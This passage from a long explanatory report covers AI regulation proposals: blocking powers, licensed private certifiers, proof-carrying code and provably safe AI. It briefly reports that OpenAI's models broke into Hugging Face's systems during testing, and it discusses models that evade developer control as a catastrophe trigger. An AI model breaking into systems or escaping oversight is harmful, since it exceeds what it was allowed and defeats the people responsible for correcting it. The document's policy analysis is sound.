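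Politico reported that Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft bill in October, which Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) describes. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. If the evaluators found an imminent danger, the department could ask a judge to suspend the model. In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which asks for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training as well as release.

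| | Models covered | Evidence | Who decides | Timing | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Those that could enable attacks or escape control | Independent safety tests | Congress, for the outright bans | Tests come before use or deployment | Outright ban on the most dangerous |
| Senate draft | Those with the most advanced capabilities | Tests, but senators disagreed on who should run them | The government, with a challenge in federal court | Before release | Yes, with its extent still under negotiation |
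| Anthropic's draft | Advanced models | Periodic assessments by registered evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing | Only for specified, imminent catastrophes |
| Amodei's plan | Frontier models, including those in training | Risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside companies | The government | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Yes, including risky training |
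| State laws in force | Frontier models | Published frameworks and incident reports | The developer | No wait for approval | None |

Of these, the Future of Life Institute's bill comes closest to certification before deployment, because nobody could use a covered system until an independent party had tested it. In 2024 the institute had already called for licensing the most advanced general-purpose systems. Developers would have to prove that a system was suitable for release, and auditors could prohibit its release. An older model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, would have created a federal office to review independent audits and issue deployment permits. Under the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft, by contrast, a developer may release its model unless somebody stops it, so a model can go on sale even if nobody has had time to examine it.

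A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar developers from deploying the most advanced AI systems until they had given a federal evaluation programme essentially everything about them, including the training data and model weights. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic AI risk, supports the bill and argues that it would give the government knowledge it needs for later action. But handing over the weights is different from passing a test, and it would create another copy that attackers could steal.

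### Which models, which examiner and how long

Some bills use a company's size to decide which models to regulate. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. They would have to publish a safety report before deploying a new frontier model. Revenue is easy to check, and the threshold spares small companies, but it would miss a small company that built a dangerous model. A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely, but a model has to be tested to find out whether the testing rules apply to it. Anthropic's framework combines the two. Capability is the main criterion, and revenue and spending thresholds cover very large developers.

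The natural public examiner is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's team of AI testers. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Great American AI Act would give CAISI $100 million a year and have it oversee private auditors. Anthropic's draft also relies on private evaluators, whom developers could pay as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a good case for public examiners instead. With only about five frontier companies to examine, a government team could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors that has yet to be built.

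The same critique concerns a June 2026 framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every new frontier model but would not let it block a release. If CAISI did not finish in time, the developer could go ahead. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on the deadline and CAISI's staffing. If evaluators needed 45 days and the law gave them 30, the developer could release the model before testing was complete. Without a deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up a harmless model indefinitely, which is what developers fear. Lorica considers short delays to complete safety testing "a reasonable compromise". A law could also let the agency extend the deadline once if it gave written reasons, so that neither side would gain much by stalling.

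In June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process in which developers can offer the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security. These arrangements give examiners time with the model, but the developer can still release it whatever they find.

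### How narrow the power to block should be

Anthropic's draft would give the government the narrowest power of the proposals in the table. It could seek to block a model only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's control. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model under the framework.

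The June shutdown explains much of the appeal of such limits. Anthropic argued that recalling models over every narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases by every frontier company, since perfect resistance to jailbreaks appears impossible. A numerical threshold and a judge would make it harder for officials to act on a hunch or punish a company they dislike. The administration had already fallen out with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the shutdown, and a published test would have made his denial easier to check.

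Critics called the draft autocratic and accused Anthropic of letting technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. That is a little unfair, because any threshold for government action involves such a judgement, including those for medicines and aircraft. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. Suppose tests show that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of anyone trying. The danger is foreseeable, but a judge could reasonably find that it is not imminent, and by the time it was, the model might have millions of users. The reported wording also sets the size of the harm without saying how likely it must be, so it is unclear whether a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths, which averages 100 deaths, would count.

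Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, proposes a broader test and warns against overly broad powers. The test would let the government block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", which would cover the virus example much more clearly. Neither test would help the hospital. If a flaw in a general-purpose model caused the dosing AI to kill patients one at a time, the deaths would not result from a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape, and the government would have to rely on medical device law.

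Under the Senate draft, the government could block a model first, and the company could then challenge the decision in court. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before blocking a model, so the model would stay in use while the case was pending. The 72-hour deadline for evaluators to report a danger also starts only when they complete their assessment, even if they noticed the danger weeks earlier. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would instead require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models. It would also let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against systems that might cause a catastrophe, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

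### Blocking training as well as release

Amodei's plan goes beyond release because he thinks AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. In September, Amodei (2026) had already called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow improvements in their models' capabilities. His November plan includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. This can happen with models that are never released to the public, so a check at release would miss it.

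Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further. His office's summary of the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes an agency that would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and enforce a ban on AI far more capable than people. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race, and objects to letting the industry police itself. A law that outsiders enforce would answer part of this objection, though the companies would still have helped write it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, careful assessments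 and a short wait may not be enough.

Lorica's objections are more practical. A ban on recursive self-improvement would have to define the term, and it is unclear whether the definition would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training program, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Lorica likes the idea of evaluating internal models before they help build their successors, but doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to make companies release a model to the public for three to nine months before using it for research, because ordinary use would not reveal what the model might do with access to a laboratory's training systems. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would at least give evaluators time to test for that, though they would still need a standard for deciding when to refuse approval.

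## Private certifiers licensed by government

Governments may struggle to hire enough expert examiners, so supporters of a middle position want governments to set the goals and license private certifiers to do the technical work. The certifiers would write detailed standards, examine developers and compete for their business, and the government could revoke their licences. The EU's notified bodies also depend on the state for their status, but they apply requirements written by others.

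### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this arrangement a regulatory market. In their first version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), governments make companies buy regulatory services from a private regulator, which can be a business or a non-profit. Their later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), is meant to stop regulators from competing for clients by being lenient. To keep its licence, a regulator has to show that its methods achieve outcomes the government has set. In banking, for example, the government could set a minimum level of consumer access to credit. Regulators would then compete on cost and efficiency, and the government could suspend or revoke the licence of any that missed the target.

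Outcome targets would suit the dosing AI well. Suppose the target is at most one serious overdose per 10,000 patients, and the systems that one regulator has approved treat 100,000 patients in a year. Those patients should suffer about ten serious overdoses at most. If they suffer 25, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, and the government has good grounds to act.

Catastrophes are too rare for governments to judge private regulators by their safety records. Suppose the target is a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, and a lax regulator allows 1 in 100. The lax regulator would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), compared with 99% for a regulator that met the target. Officials would therefore learn very little from a clean record and would have to judge the regulator's methods instead. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need the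 expertise to evaluate private regulators, so a regulatory market might reduce the hiring problem but would not remove it.

### Ball's exchange of certification for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on regulatory markets but makes certification voluntary. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification of AI.

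Under this scheme, a legislature would create a commission to license the certifiers. A federal commission would include officials such as the director of NIST and members appointed by Congress and the president. It would license organisations that have technical and legal credibility and can demonstrate their independence from the AI industry. It could also investigate certifiers and revoke their licences, but Ball would not give it broad rulemaking power, because politicians might use it for other causes.

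Each certifier publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer that wants a certificate chooses a certifier, shows that it meets the standards, and undergoes an annual audit. Ball thinks regulation should focus on the company instead of individual models, partly because developers update their models almost weekly. An auditor could then also examine internal models and research practices.

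In return, the developer gets a "safe harbor" from tort claims, which are lawsuits over wrongful acts that injure people or damage property. The safe harbor covers only harm caused by other people's misuse of a model. If a customer used a certified company's model to empty strangers' bank accounts, the victims could sue the customer but not the company. The developer would still be liable for harm from its own use of a model, so the safe harbor would not have protected OpenAI when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. It presumably also would not cover an overdose during normal use of the dosing AI, because nobody would have misused the AI.

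A developer loses the protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its certifier finds that the developer no longer meets the standards and revokes the protection. The developer also loses the protection if the commission revokes the certifier's licence, even if the developer has done nothing wrong.

Ball defends the exchange by arguing that courts are badly suited to setting safety standards for AI, because judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first standards, based on whichever cases happened to reach trial. Ball also points out that phone companies are not liable when somebody uses a phone to commit fraud. The comparison is reasonable, but Ball acknowledges that many of the industries with such protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. An AI developer, by contrast, would get this protection by joining a scheme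 voluntarily and choosing its own regulator.

The scheme could also leave some victims without compensation. Someone who lost their savings to an anonymous fraudster, for example, might get nothing from anyone. Ball notes that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85% under the US programme for vaccine injuries. But that programme pays people who would otherwise have to sue, and Ball proposes no equivalent. Ball would accept weaker versions of the protection, such as one that applies only to property damage below $500 million. Another option is a "rebuttable presumption", under which a court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the evidence shows otherwise.

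### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

In March 2025 California legislators began considering Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), a broader version of this exchange. The state's attorney general would designate private certifiers, and a certificate would protect against almost all claims for injury or property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, gives the example of a company that uses certified self-driving software despite noticing serious safety problems. If one of its cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not successfully sue the company or the developer unless the misconduct was intentional. Ball's safe harbour is much narrower, since it covers only misuse by others and ends if the developer is grossly negligent.

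Fathom sponsored the bill and named itself as one of the few organisations qualified to become a certifier. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one certifier and would not have been able to change an applicant's plan. Applicants would have audited their own independence. Consumer lawyers opposed the bill because of the immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed it, objecting that terms such as "heightened care" were vague and that industry was excluded from the certifiers.

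The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption. By June 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption and would have created a seven-member state commission to publish voluntary standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI, and legislators later dropped the commission. The governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

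The final text of SB 813 (CalMatters, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard the agency has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Consumer lawyers argued in 2025 that courts could already weigh this kind of evidence, so the law probably gives developers little extra protection. Their main reason to volunteer for an audit will be to earn customers' trust. CIO Dive reported that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

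### Other laws and bills on independent verification

| Measure | Main provision | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The state designates verifiers, and developers may choose to use them | Signed in September 2026, with criteria due by January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year | Signed in July 2026, with most provisions applying from January 2027 |
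| Virginia SB 384 / HB 797 | A legislative commission studies the idea | Signed in April 2026 |
| Connecticut pilot | Verifiers assess AI products whose makers volunteer | Passed by the legislature in 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | The largest developers must hire a licensed verifier | Introduced in July 2026 and still in committee in September |

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first US state AI law to require independent auditors. The auditors will check whether a developer complies with the law, including the duty to follow its own published safety framework. Fathom (2026) welcomed the Virginia law as the first in any state to advance independent verification, but that law only orders a study.

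The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much closer to Hadfield and Clark's original idea, because it is compulsory and requires a judgment on whether the precautions are good enough. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from earlier in the year. Its verification rules cover developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier would report to the developer and the department at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the plans were adequate.

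A developer could release a model without waiting for a favourable report, so none of this amounts to certification before deployment. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have up to 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

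### The most lenient certifier

The main worry about all these schemes is that developers will choose the certifier that requires the least. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of "a race to the bottom", since certifiers that compete for clients have a reason to lower their standards. Even when certifiers are honest, they may disagree about how much testing is enough, and the one that requires less will be cheaper and faster and will probably get more clients.

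A clear government target would limit this, but the FRONTIER Act's target is loose. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. One verifier could accept a 1% chance of disaster from a model that might speed up cancer research, while another could reject the same risk. However, the bill requires the Commerce Department to approve every part of a verifier's plan before licensing it. How well this worked would depend largely on how strict the reviews were and whether the department had staff who could spot a weak test.

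Supporters of licensing see the looseness as an advantage. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, because capabilities and best practices will change. But this flexibility leaves more decisions to the verifier, so the government's power to punish a bad one becomes more important.

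Ball's proposal would give careful developers a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lax. If a certifier's poor oversight let one client cause a major harm, the commission could revoke the certifier's licence, and all its clients would lose their legal protection. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence because doing so would hurt innocent companies, especially if half the industry had chosen the same certifier.

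A shortage of certifiers would make revocation even harder. If only two or three can do the work, closing one could leave its clients with nobody to examine them. In 2025 Fathom thought only a handful of organisations were qualified, and industry groups told California legislators that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent". The work can also be expensive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 in computing credits to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI, whose models were under investigation, provided the credits free.

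Under the FRONTIER Act, the department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected. The verifier could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer had failed to act. This exception rewards verifiers for reporting problems, although some might protect themselves by listing every conceivable one. The bill also shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims would have to show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a verifier that was merely careless would risk little beyond losing its licence.

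Revoking a certifier's licence also does nothing for people already hurt. Under the original SB 813, a developer was protected if its system had a certificate at the time of the injury, even if the state later shut down the certifier. Ball does not say whether revocation would remove protection for earlier harms. Suppose a certifier's client contributes to a disaster in May, and the commission revokes the certifier's licence in August. If the protection ends only in August, the victims still cannot sue the client unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Retroactive liability would remove the protection from the date the certifier's failures began. That would be a stronger deterrent, but it would expose careful clients to claims they had no reason to expect and make certification less attractive to everyone.

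None of these remedies has yet been tried on AI certifiers. California has enacted a rule barring developers from making a verifier's payment depend on its findings, but is still working out how to designate verifiers. Governments have more experience revoking licences in other fields, and EU states can already withdraw a notified body's designation. Nobody has yet shown that the threat of losing a licence would work on a certifier whose few clients are among the richest companies in the world.

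Companies can already buy private certificates without a special licensing scheme. TÜV Austria offers its own certificate, and other certifiers assess companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, links certification to insurance through AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents.

Insurance gives insurers a financial reason to set strict standards, because lenient ones lead to more claims. It works best for frequent, modest losses, such as those from a customer service agent that promises refunds it shouldn't. A policy caps the payout, so an insurer has much less reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times the cap or a thousand times. Insurers also dislike risks they cannot price. Ball recounts that in the 1980s American vaccine makers, day-care providers and town governments struggled to get affordable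 cover because the results of lawsuits had become unpredictable.

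## Proof-carrying code in place of an authority

A hospital that relies on a private certifier has to trust that the certifier is competent and that the developer's fees have not influenced it. Proof-carrying code, the technique Russell recommended to the Senate, would replace the certifier with a mathematical proof. The developer sends the proof with the program, and the hospital's own computer checks the proof before running the program.

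George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s for the narrower problem of safely running applications' code in the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls the whole machine. Some applications run faster if they can put a little of their own code there, but faulty or malicious code in the kernel can crash the machine or read anybody's data. One solution is to accept only code with a trusted person's digital signature. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, called this weak because it depends on "personal authority", and even trusted people make mistakes or occasionally act maliciously.

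### How the receiver checks a program

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), the receiver of the code first publishes a safety policy. The policy includes a precondition, which states what the receiver guarantees when it starts the program, such as which parts of memory the program may read. It also lists the rules of logic and arithmetic that a proof may use, and includes a condition generator, a tool that produces a logical formula from the program's instructions. If the formula is true, the program cannot break the policy.

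The producer runs the generator on its program, finds a proof of the resulting formula, and sends the program and proof together. The receiver runs the generator on the program it received and checks that the proof establishes exactly the formula this produces. If it does, the receiver can run the program any number of times without monitoring it.

Suppose the hospital's pump stores the maximum hourly doses of *n* drugs in a table, with entries numbered from 0 to *n* − 1. Another company supplies a short program that looks up entry *i*:

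1. If *i* < 0 or *i* ≥ *n*, stop and report an error.
2. Read entry *i*.
3. Return the value.

Without line 1, a request for entry *n* would make the program read whatever came next in memory, and the pump might use part of a phone number as a dose limit. Let R(*k*) mean that the program is allowed to read entry *k*. The pump's precondition is that R(*k*) holds for every *k* from 0 to *n* − 1.

The generator works backwards from the end of the program. Returning a value requires nothing. Reading entry *i* requires R(*i*). The program gets past line 1 only when 0 ≤ *i* < *n*, so R(*i*) has to hold only in that case. Adding the precondition gives the full formula, in which ⇒ means "implies":

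(for every *k*, 0 ≤ *k* < *n* ⇒ R(*k*)) ⇒ (0 ≤ *i* < *n* ⇒ R(*i*))

The producer has to prove this for all values of *i* and *n*. The proof is short:

1. Assume the precondition: for every *k*, 0 ≤ *k* < *n* ⇒ R(*k*).
2. Assume that the program got past line 1: 0 ≤ *i* < *n*.
3. Replace *k* with *i* in step 1: 0 ≤ *i* < *n* ⇒ R(*i*).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give R(*i*).

Someone who intercepts the program could alter it or the proof before it reaches the pump. The table shows what would happen.

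| Change | New formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete line 1 | Requires R(*i*) for every *i* | The check fails, and no valid proof exists |
| Replace *i* ≥ *n* with *i* > *n* | Also requires R(*n*) | The check fails, and no valid proof exists |
| Replace *i* ≥ *n* with *i* ≥ *n* − 1 | Requires slightly less than before | The check fails until someone supplies a matching proof, after which the program runs safely but can't look up the last drug |
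| Alter a step of the proof | Same as before | The check fails unless the altered proof is also valid |
| Add 1 to the value in line 3 | Same as before | The check succeeds, and the program stays inside the table but returns the wrong limit |

The last change could cause an overdose. The check doesn't catch it because the policy only covers which memory the program reads. The hospital could add a postcondition (a requirement on the result) that the returned value equal entry *i*. Necula and Lee's method allows postconditions, but somebody has to think of them.

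Computer arithmetic and loops complicate the proof. The processor in Necula and Lee's experiments stores numbers in 64 bits, so a sum that gets too large wraps round to a small number, and some familiar rules of arithmetic hold only under extra assumptions. Loops are harder still. The generator cannot work backwards through an unknown number of repetitions, so the producer must supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass. For a loop that reads the whole table in order, the invariant could be that *i* is never negative, and the loop's test, *i* < *n*, sets the upper limit.

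### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that examine each packet of data arriving from a network and determine whether to pass it to an application. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. Filters also had to leave certain processor registers unchanged and could only jump forwards, so they could not run forever.

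The researchers wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, which gives close control over a processor's instructions, and ran them on a 175 MHz workstation.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size of program with proof | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
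| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called "a toy", took 5 to 10 seconds to produce a proof when it needed no help. When it got stuck, the programmer usually had to add a new fact about arithmetic.

They then timed the filters against equivalent ones made safe in other ways, using 200,000 packets recorded on a busy university network. The standard BSD Packet Filter (BPF), which checks each operation as it runs, was about ten times slower. The proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster than filters with safety checks inserted into their code. They were also faster than filters written in Modula-3, a safe programming language, though some of that lead probably came from their hand-tuned assembly code.

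Checking the proof made these filters slower to start. The TCP filter made up the lost time against BPF after 1,200 packets, which took about a second on that network, and against the filter with inserted checks after 28,000 packets, or about half a minute.

All four filters were tiny and had no loops. Necula and Lee also tried a 39-instruction routine with a loop, which ran twice as fast as the operating system's standard version and took 3.6 ms to check. But they had to write the loop invariant by hand, which they considered the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically.

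### Why proofs are hard to find and easy to check

A checker reads a proof once, confirming that each step correctly applies one of the permitted rules. Finding the proof means choosing those steps, and with ten plausible choices at each point, there would be 10²⁰ candidate proofs of 20 steps. Checking any one of them would still take only 20 steps. Good provers avoid most useless choices, but no program can settle every formula of the kind Necula and Lee use.

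A producer who can't find a proof can change the program instead. If it is too hard to prove that *i* is always less than *n*, the producer can add a test like the one in line 1. The proof is then easy, and the program runs slightly slower.

AI is greatly reducing the work needed to produce proofs. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026), an AI coding assistant proved that one stage of a compiler preserves a program's meaning. It wrote about 7,800 lines of proof in roughly 96 hours, with human guidance but no human-written proof. Its template was a 5,300-line proof about a closely related stage, which had taken experts several months. The effort of finding proofs is therefore a much weaker objection to proof-carrying code than it was in the 1990s.

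### What the receiver still has to trust

Although the receiver no longer has to trust the producer, it must still trust its own tools. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel (2001) asked who would verify the verifier. The condition generator in one commercial system had 23,000 lines of code, and a bug in it could lead the producer to prove the wrong formula and the receiver to accept it. For example, if the generator overlooked line 2 of the lookup program, the formula would require nothing, and any program with that flaw would pass.

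Appel's group at Princeton therefore got rid of the generator. They described in logic what each processor instruction does and required a proof, based directly on that description, that the program would never do anything illegal. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) reports that the receiver then had to trust fewer than 2,700 lines of code. The receiver had to trust 36,000 lines with an earlier proof-carrying system for Java, and between 50,000 and 200,000 with ordinary Java systems.

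Of those lines, 1,865 were the specification, which defines what the proof has to establish. Over half of the specification described the processor's instructions, and only 105 lines stated the safety rule. Appel and colleagues warned that an accurate checker "does no good if it checks the wrong theorem". Their system made this mistake less likely because a person could read the whole specification. But the system covered only memory use and illegal instructions, and a specification for safe dosing would be much harder to write.

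The hardware also has to behave as the specification describes, because a faulty chip could make a proven program misbehave. Necula and Lee deliberately left out details such as the processor's timing and its cache, a small store of recently used data. A program can leak a secret through the time it takes to run, even if it never reads forbidden memory. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, a blog post by a former student of Necula, notes that researchers have built prototypes that prove a program has no such leaks, but these proofs require a different specification.

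### Proofs and the Linux kernel

Proof-carrying code spread mainly among researchers. Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* says Appel's project had all its pieces working together by 2005 and its mathematical methods led to later tools for proving programs correct. In 2009, NASA published the proceedings of the third workshop on the subject. But few people used the technique when Russell recommended it in 2023.

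The closest widely used system to proof-carrying code is probably the eBPF verifier in Linux. eBPF grew out of the packet filter that Necula and Lee had used for comparison, and lets users add small programs to the kernel for tasks such as monitoring and networking. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), the verifier analyzes each program when a user loads it and lets it run only if the analysis finds it safe. The kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier*, explains that the verifier follows every possible path through the program and tracks what each register could contain. The programmer supplies no proof, so the kernel has to do all the analysis.

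The verifier uses approximations to keep this manageable, so it rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two pieces of data, one after the other, into an 800-byte space. If the first takes up *u* bytes, the program allows the second at most 800 − *u*, so the total can never exceed 800. But the verifier tracks the two sizes separately. In its analysis, the second piece can start anywhere from 0 to 800 and be 0 to 800 bytes long, so it could end at byte 1,600, and the verifier rejects the program.

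A proof can fill this gap. Sun's *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (November 2025) proposed that, when the verifier cannot show that a program is safe, the kernel should output the condition that must be proved and let ordinary software outside the kernel look for a proof. That software can have over 500,000 lines of code, but none of it has to be trusted because the kernel checks the proof with a checker of about 5,000 lines. This allowed the kernel to accept 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected, and it checked even the largest proofs, of about 8 megabytes, in roughly three seconds. Alexei Starovoitov, who helps maintain eBPF, sent questions about the rejected programs but stressed that his reply was "not a review yet" (Starovoitov, 2025).

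Cai and colleagues found 13 previously unknown bugs in the checker while describing it in formal logic. It left some proof steps unchecked, and some of its rules were mathematically wrong. The researchers showed that an attacker could forge a proof and get a dangerous program into the kernel. This is the most serious practical evidence against trusting a checker just because it is small, since all these mistakes went unnoticed in 5,000 lines.

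Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs. It handles the 800-byte example with a 33-step, 852-byte proof, and overall it runs 1.3 times as fast as the checker it replaces. Users would still have to trust the C compiler, the part of the kernel that states the condition, and the descriptions of how the kernel and the programming language behave.

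### Tegmark and Omohundro's extension to AI

A memory-safe AI can still give dangerous advice. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to extend proofs from memory use to any requirement people can state precisely, and from software to the machines it controls. They call their approach the only guaranteed way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expect will eventually surpass the best humans.

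They define several building blocks:

- **Provably compliant hardware** is hardware that provably meets a formal specification. A graphics processor of this kind, for instance, would run only proof-carrying code that met its specification.
- **A provable contract** is secure hardware that checks whether an action complies with a specification before allowing it. The hospital's pump could demand a proof that a dose is within the limit before it moves the syringe.
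- **A provable meta-contract** controls how people can create or change other contracts. It could require a vote of the hospital's pharmacists before anyone raised the dose limit.

A terrorist group that wanted to release an artificial virus would then face several barriers. The AI would not design the virus without a proof that it was harmless to people, the processors would not run an uncertified AI, and the DNA synthesis machine would not make the virus without a proof of safety. Any one of these barriers would stop the attack if it worked. But each would need a formal definition of harm, and it is far harder to define "harmless to people" for a virus than "inside the table" for a memory address.

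Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan to drug regulation, in which a company must prove to experts at an agency that its product meets safety standards. Society would agree on the standards for AI, but hardware would enforce them automatically. Makers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to ensure that it ran only code that came with a proof of compliance. In a talk, Tegmark contrasted this kind of proof with "the weak sense of persuading some judge".

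Their most controversial prediction is that most of the powerful systems people deploy would not be neural networks, because the inner workings of networks such as language models look too messy to verify. They argue that a network's great strength is learning, and that ordinary software could often do what the network has learned to do just as efficiently. Developers would therefore use neural networks to discover methods and to write programs and proofs, but would deploy only the programs.

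The maker of the dosing AI could train a network on old patient records to find out how kidney function should affect the dose. An AI would turn this knowledge into a conventional program, along with a proof that the dose never exceeds *m* × *w*. The hospital would install the program and never run the network. This approach is quite plausible for dosing, where doctors already use formulas. It is less plausible for recognising a runway in a photograph, since nobody has managed to write down a complete rule for what a runway looks like.

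Tegmark and Omohundro suggest two ways to get the program. An AI could write it directly, or another AI could study the network's internal workings and extract what the network has learned. They admit that an AI might need to be an AGI before it could turn all of its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, is more hopeful and conjectures that smarter networks will be able to export a larger share of what they know. He reported that AI could write code and a proof to match a given specification 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. AI has improved a lot since then. But these tests start from an existing specification, so even a perfect score would not show that a network's knowledge of runways or patients can be turned into a program.

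Tegmark and Omohundro base their claim that proof is the only path on a theorem of logic. They argue that because computers have a finite number of states, a safety property without a proof must be false, so there must be a way to violate it that a sufficiently powerful AI might find. This works for a fully specified machine, but a proof can exist and still be far too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one does not show that the machine is unsafe. The argument also covers only what the specification describes. Tegmark and Omohundro list reliable sensors and detection of physical tampering among the unsolved problems, and critics doubt that anyone can specify the relevant parts of the physical world well enough.

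### Proving one answer at a time

Another approach leaves the neural network in place and requires proofs only about its outputs. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) calls this proof-carrying output. A named authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can evaluate for any input *x* and answer *y*. The answer complies if φ(*x*, *y*) = 1, and the AI must supply a proof that it does.

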